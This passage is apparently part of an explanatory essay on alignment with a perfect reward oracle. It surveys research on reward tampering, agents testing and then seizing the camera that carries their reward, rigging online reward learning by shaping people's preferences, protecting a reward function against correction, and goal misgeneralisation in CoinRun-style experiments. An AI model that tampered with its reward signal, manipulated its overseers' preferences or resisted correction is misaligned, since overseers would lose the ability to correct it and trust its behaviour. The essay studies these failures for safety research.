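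Suppose the person is a *no-regret* learner, which means only that their average loss per choice goes to zero over time. The system can then guess that whatever they chose last is what they like best. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own loss while learning. But the system can learn nothing else for certain. Someone who always picks thrillers would make the same choices whether they enjoyed comedies just as much or hated them. If no thrillers were available, the system would have no basis for recommending anything.

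The system can learn more if the person makes mistakes in a regular way. In the *Boltzmann* model, the person is a soft maximiser like Kosoy's advisor, who chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is how much they currently think they will enjoy it. Someone who picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% of the time expects to enjoy thrillers more by $1/\beta$. The system can therefore use how often the person picks an inferior option to infer how much worse they expect it to be.

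Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this model the system can estimate the full reward function, apart from an arbitrary constant, by counting how often the person chooses each option. The system's error consists of the error in estimating what the person currently believes and the error in those beliefs. For a person who learns at a typical rate, the total error over $T$ choices grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so the average error per choice goes to zero. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for error measured by how well the system predicts the person's eventual choice probabilities.

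The Boltzmann model is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the guarantee depends on people actually choosing this way. The observer also has to know β, because the same 73% and 27% imply a difference of 1 if β is 1 but 0.5 if β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the model doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate every reward exactly.

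The estimates are also worst for options that people rarely choose. The bound grows as the least likely choice becomes rarer, and it applies only after the person has chosen every option at least once. Someone who knows that one of ten bottles contains poison will almost never pick it, so their choices give the system little evidence of how bad it is.

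## Where the two problems do not come apart

Splitting an agent's loss into a value gap and a learning gap assumes that the standard stays the same while the agent learns. A perfect oracle doesn't guarantee this. The agent may alter the signal that carries the scores or the people whose preferences the oracle extrapolates. It may also learn a goal that agrees with every score it has received but conflicts with the oracle's scores in new situations. An action that the agent tries at random may have different consequences from the same action chosen on purpose, so even accurate scores can mislead it.

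### Altering the signal

Suppose the oracle reports each day's reward and the robot has a discount factor of 0.95. Honest work earns 0.4 a day, for a discounted total of 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8. The robot could instead interfere with the channel that brings it the scores. The oracle correctly scores that action −10, but from the next day on the channel shows 1 a day whatever the robot does, which adds 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Interfering therefore totals 9, more than the 8 from honest work, so a robot that maximises the discounted sum of its signals will interfere even though the oracle has never given a wrong score.

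A robot that always took the action with the highest present score would not interfere with the channel, because −10 is less than 0.4. But if the scores are daily rewards, that robot would also never water a dry plant, so it needs an oracle that reports $Q^*$. It also needs the score before it acts, because if it interfered with the channel even once to see what happened, it would have no true scores left to learn from.

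Honest work is the better choice for the robot only if the penalty for interfering is more than (γ − 0.4) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This threshold is 5 when γ is 0.9, 11 when it is 0.95 and 59 when it is 0.99, so the further ahead the robot looks, the larger the penalty has to be. An oracle that truthfully reports how bad one day was can't raise the penalty to meet the threshold.

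Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *reward tampering* and distinguish it from *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward's definition. A perfect oracle makes no mistakes, so it rules out gaming but not tampering.

Everitt and Hutter analyse the incentive with a causal diagram. One path runs from the agent's action through the state of the world to the reward. If the agent can also affect the rule that assigns rewards, another path runs from the action through that rule to the reward. The agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to the reward, unless the path passes through its own later actions, in which case it has an incentive only to become better informed. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because these indicate what an agent will tend to do as it becomes more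 capable, though what a particular agent does also depends on its training.

In the running example, an agent moves objects around a grid. It earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock there, but it can reverse the sign of either reward by walking onto a certain square. With one diamond and one rock, it can earn at most 1 without doing so, by delivering only the diamond. If it first reverses the sign for rocks, it can deliver both objects and receive 2, although the result is worth 0 by the user's standard.

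The remedy they examine, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, is for the agent to judge imagined futures by its current reward function. The robot would then use today's oracle to score the days after it had interfered. If today's oracle would give those idle days 0, interfering is worth −10 and honest work is worth 8. This requires what Everitt and Hutter call *query access*, the ability to get a score for a situation without being in it. A model that predicts future rewards from past ones cannot replace query access, because if the agent has ever encountered altered rewards, an accurate model will predict that altering them brings more reward.

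An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees how a new one would change its later behaviour, has a reason to protect the present one, even against its users. Everitt and Hutter consider this a drawback, because users may need to correct a bad reward function. A perfect oracle never needs correcting, so in this case the protection is desirable. They also describe an agent that ignores how such changes would affect its later behaviour. It has no reason to resist correction, but it would cross the squares that reverse its rewards if they lay on the shortest path.

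All this assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the oracle's score and not the number that reaches it. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why perfect scores alone can't establish this. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing exactly how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit the agent's entire history as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

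Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to test the two hypotheses, for instance by holding a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number the camera saw, and from then on the agent would have an incentive to control what the camera sees.

This prediction assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and that it understands the value of information. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis, that it loses little by running the test, and that controlling the camera is possible. Cohen thinks the assumption about bias fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates games. He has also designed an agent that doesn't seek information in this way.

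An interviewer suggests showing the agent false numbers during training and marking them as wrong. Cohen replies that if people mark them by pressing a button, the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He says enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he would like someone to test this. Unless they do, the thought experiment has to assume that the agent can't reach the channel, or that it already cares about what the oracle is judging.

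### Altering what people want

Even if the channel is secure, the robot may be able to influence the preferences that the oracle reports. As the bonsai example showed, what the plant's owner ends up wanting can depend on the order of her experiences. A robot that finds pruning easier than looking after an unpruned plant therefore has a reason to send her to the bonsai grower before she visits the forest. If the oracle extrapolates from the person she has become, it will then correctly report that she wants the plant pruned.

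Extrapolation blocks some kinds of manipulation. If the robot persuaded her that pruned plants never die, the oracle would correct the false belief, and any preference based on it would disappear. But a taste she acquired through real experience may not rest on a mistake, in which case more information won't remove it. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a social network that optimises its users' reactions and gradually erodes a user's judgement until the user likes whatever it shows. They label this case "possibly real".

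Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent that is still learning its reward function can push the result in the direction it prefers. Let $h$ be a complete history of what the agent did and saw, and let $e(h)$ be the reward function that the learning process settles on after that history, averaged if it remains uncertain. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the expected result

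$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. Rewards come more easily in banking, so the child would get 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right.

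| Parent asked | Answer | Worth by the banker's rewards | Worth by the doctor's rewards | Total the child counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mother | banker | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| father | doctor | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard, yet the child asks the mother, because asking her scores 9 and asking him scores 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do this.

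A riggable agent may also avoid learning something it already knows. In one simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent gives the two reward functions equal weight until it asks. It therefore values fetching the money without asking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for a move. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard the agent earns −0.1. It could have earned 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

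An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a one-half chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rewards.

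The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's experience reveals. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only learn what was written. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write it itself.

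The same choice arises for the oracle. If it extrapolates from the owner as she was just before the robot was switched on, the robot gains nothing by changing her. Her starting preferences can cover many later events, such as what to do with the plant if she develops an allergy. But if she later embraces an outlook she would have rejected at the start, the robot would go on serving her earlier one. People born later would count only to the extent that people alive at the start cared about them.

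Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a real learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

A less rigid option is to use the preferences people would have had if nobody had ever switched the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues show that a hypothetical standard of this kind can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The standard would let the owner's preferences develop over the years but exclude the robot's influence on them, good or bad. If living with the robot gave her a love of gardening, that wouldn't count. After ten years, the preferences the robot serves might differ from the ones she actually has.

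Somebody therefore has to decide which changes in people's preferences the oracle's scores should reflect. That decision is part of the value problem, but it is pressing only because a learner can cause such changes. If the oracle's definition doesn't specify where extrapolation starts, the decision hasn't been made.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right scores

Even an agent that can't influence the scores or the people has to generalise to situations in which nobody has scored it. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout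 training, but going right had always earned the same score as getting the coin. This kind of failure, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

More varied training helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to go for coins anywhere in it.

Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was still running past the coin, and the paper suggests that its small advantage came from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

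Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how ordinary training can allow this. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best, it accepts this one. Now suppose that after training the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes, and going to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each of those. The mouse then loses more than 0.72 on average.

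The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective excludes it. An adversary picks the mazes in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that regret low. If the mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner. A policy whose highest regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible is within 0.01 of optimal in any mixture of those mazes.

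This proof assumes that designers can train the agent in the mazes that matter and that the reward there is reliable. The oracle supplies the reliable reward but not the mazes. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed mixture of mazes, but they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

The most recent evidence suggests that the learner itself strongly influences which goal it acquires. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape in small mazes. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 trained on one goal and then another. Each training maze contained only the goal object, so agents never had to choose between objects to earn the reward. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, testing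 all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in their training determined what they should do. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent's preference between two objects depended on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to some pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs.

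The reward was not the only influence on these preferences. The agents tended to generalise by shape rather than colour, and a cross was the feature with the strongest effect. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal didn't share their features. If the two goals did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change what the agent learned to pursue.

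Brown and Young also built a simple model that accurately predicted an agent's preferences from its training history, even for types of training the model hadn't been fitted to. If similar predictions were possible for larger systems, designers could choose the training that leads to the right goal. So far the evidence comes from a deliberately simple setting.

How much the wrong goal matters depends on whether the oracle remains available after training. If it does, and it scores every available action in advance, the agent can follow the scores. If it scores actions only afterwards, an agent that runs past the coin gets a low score and can correct itself, unless the mistake can't be undone. If the oracle is removed after training, the agent may keep running to the end of every level. A learner that influences its own exploration also influences what gets scored, so it may never reach the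 situations where the scores would correct its goal. To avoid this problem, one has to assume either that the oracle remains available or that training covers every situation in which a wrong goal would lead to different behaviour.

### Wanting the score or wanting the plant to thrive

Alex Turner, who argues against dividing alignment into two problems, also objects to building an agent that aims to satisfy a grader. Suppose one robot wants a healthy plant and another wants the owner to give its plant a high mark. They behave alike at first, but as they become cleverer, the second notices what impresses the owner besides health and looks for plans that exploit it. The more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one that gets a high mark for the wrong reason. Turner doubts that any grader can withstand this kind of search, and he expects the same trouble with goals much simpler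 than human values, such as producing diamonds.

The objection is strong against real graders, but a perfect oracle can't be fooled, so it never scores a plan higher than the plan deserves. The difficulty returns if the robot chooses plans by its own estimate of the oracle's score, because a wide search will tend to pick plans that the estimate overrates. The robot can avoid this by having the oracle score the chosen plan before carrying it out, but only if the oracle is still available.

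Turner proposes instead to use a grader during training to make the agent care about the plant itself. That removes the motive to please the grader, but the training may instil some other goal, as it did in the coin game. Training an agent to want high scores also carries a risk, because the agent then has a reason to interfere with the signal.

Researchers disagree about which kind of agent training produces. Turner holds that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. In the discussion of his March 2026 essay on AIXI, Wyeth says he thinks the pressure on systems to pursue reward will grow. He expects developers to train systems on longer tasks and keep updating them while they work, and suggests that developers may find it useful to show systems their rewards directly.

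He still sees several ways a system might pursue something other than reward. The rewards it learned to seek may no longer exist in the same form after training. It may come to think about itself differently and stop pursuing reward. Or it may have been pursuing some stand-in for reward all along, and the difference may show only when circumstances change.

Wyeth has become less worried about the last two. A capable system must have earned reward across a very wide range of tasks and through several changes of circumstance. He asks why a new situation that could break its goal wouldn't also break its abilities. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed the agent's wrong goal but left its abilities intact, which partly answers his question. But that agent had trained on a narrow range of levels, and more varied training largely solved the problem, which supports Wyeth's emphasis on breadth. He says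 he is still confused about parts of the question and doesn't recommend assuming there is no problem.

### Acting at random and acting on purpose

Exploration assumes that an action tried at random shows what would happen if the agent chose it deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example where this assumption fails. An agent that occasionally acts at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it.

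Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent, stealing is worth another 3, and an oracle scores the agent's actions by its own interests alone. The agent's program is honest except for one random action in a hundred, and the interviewer overlooks rare anomalies. When one of the random actions is a theft, the agent scores 13 instead of 10, concludes that stealing is better, and makes it its policy. The next interviewer reads the new program and rejects the agent, which gets 0. The score of 13 was correct for a theft that nobody could predict, but it doesn't apply when stealing is the agent's policy.

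The example doesn't depend on wrongdoing, and the error can go the other way. Suppose the plant's owner has a neighbour who enjoys gardening and can read the robot's program. The neighbour waters the plant whenever the soil is dry and the program would leave it alone. The robot's present policy is to water dry soil, which is worth 10. If it randomly leaves the dry plant alone one morning, the neighbour doesn't come, because she expects the robot to water it. The plant stays dry, and the oracle scores the action 9.5. If the robot left dry plants alone as a policy, the neighbour would water them, the robot would have less work to do, and the value would be about 12.1. But because 9.5 is less than 10, the robot keeps watering and never finds the better policy, even though every score was exact.

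Including the neighbour's expectations in the description of the situation makes the scores consistent, because leaving the plant alone is worth 9.5 when she expects the robot to water it. But the robot can get into the better situation only by changing its policy, not by any single action, and the scores for single actions give it no reason to change.

Agents could avoid the problem by not exploring at random, but Demski and Garrabrant explain why this creates another one. An agent that knows its own program may be certain of what it will do. If it then asks what would happen if it did something else, it has to condition on an event with probability 0:

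$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Being slightly uncertain about its own actions doesn't guarantee that an agent will reason sensibly. Suppose an agent always takes the left-hand path, and only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it go right. It may conclude that going right would be disastrous, because it would go right only if it were damaged. If this is why it always goes left, it has reasoned badly.

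Random exploration gives the agent real experience of the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant add that this works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and fail to apply what it learned to its ordinary decisions. Because exploration is unpredictable, the neighbour also stays at home on the morning when the robot skips the watering.

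The robot could instead try a whole policy for a month. This would work if the neighbour judged the robot by its habits, since she would soon notice the change. But if she reads its program, she may see that the policy is only a trial and respond to that. The difficulty arises only when something in the environment predicts the agent or reasons as it does. The plant does neither, so its response to water doesn't depend on why the robot pours it.

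The original guarantee therefore also requires that what follows an action depends on the situation and the action, not on the policy behind it. Otherwise, the oracle has to score whole policies, because a single score for each action can't be right both when the action is chosen at random and when it is chosen deliberately. With 20 situations and two actions in each, that means about a million scores instead of 40.
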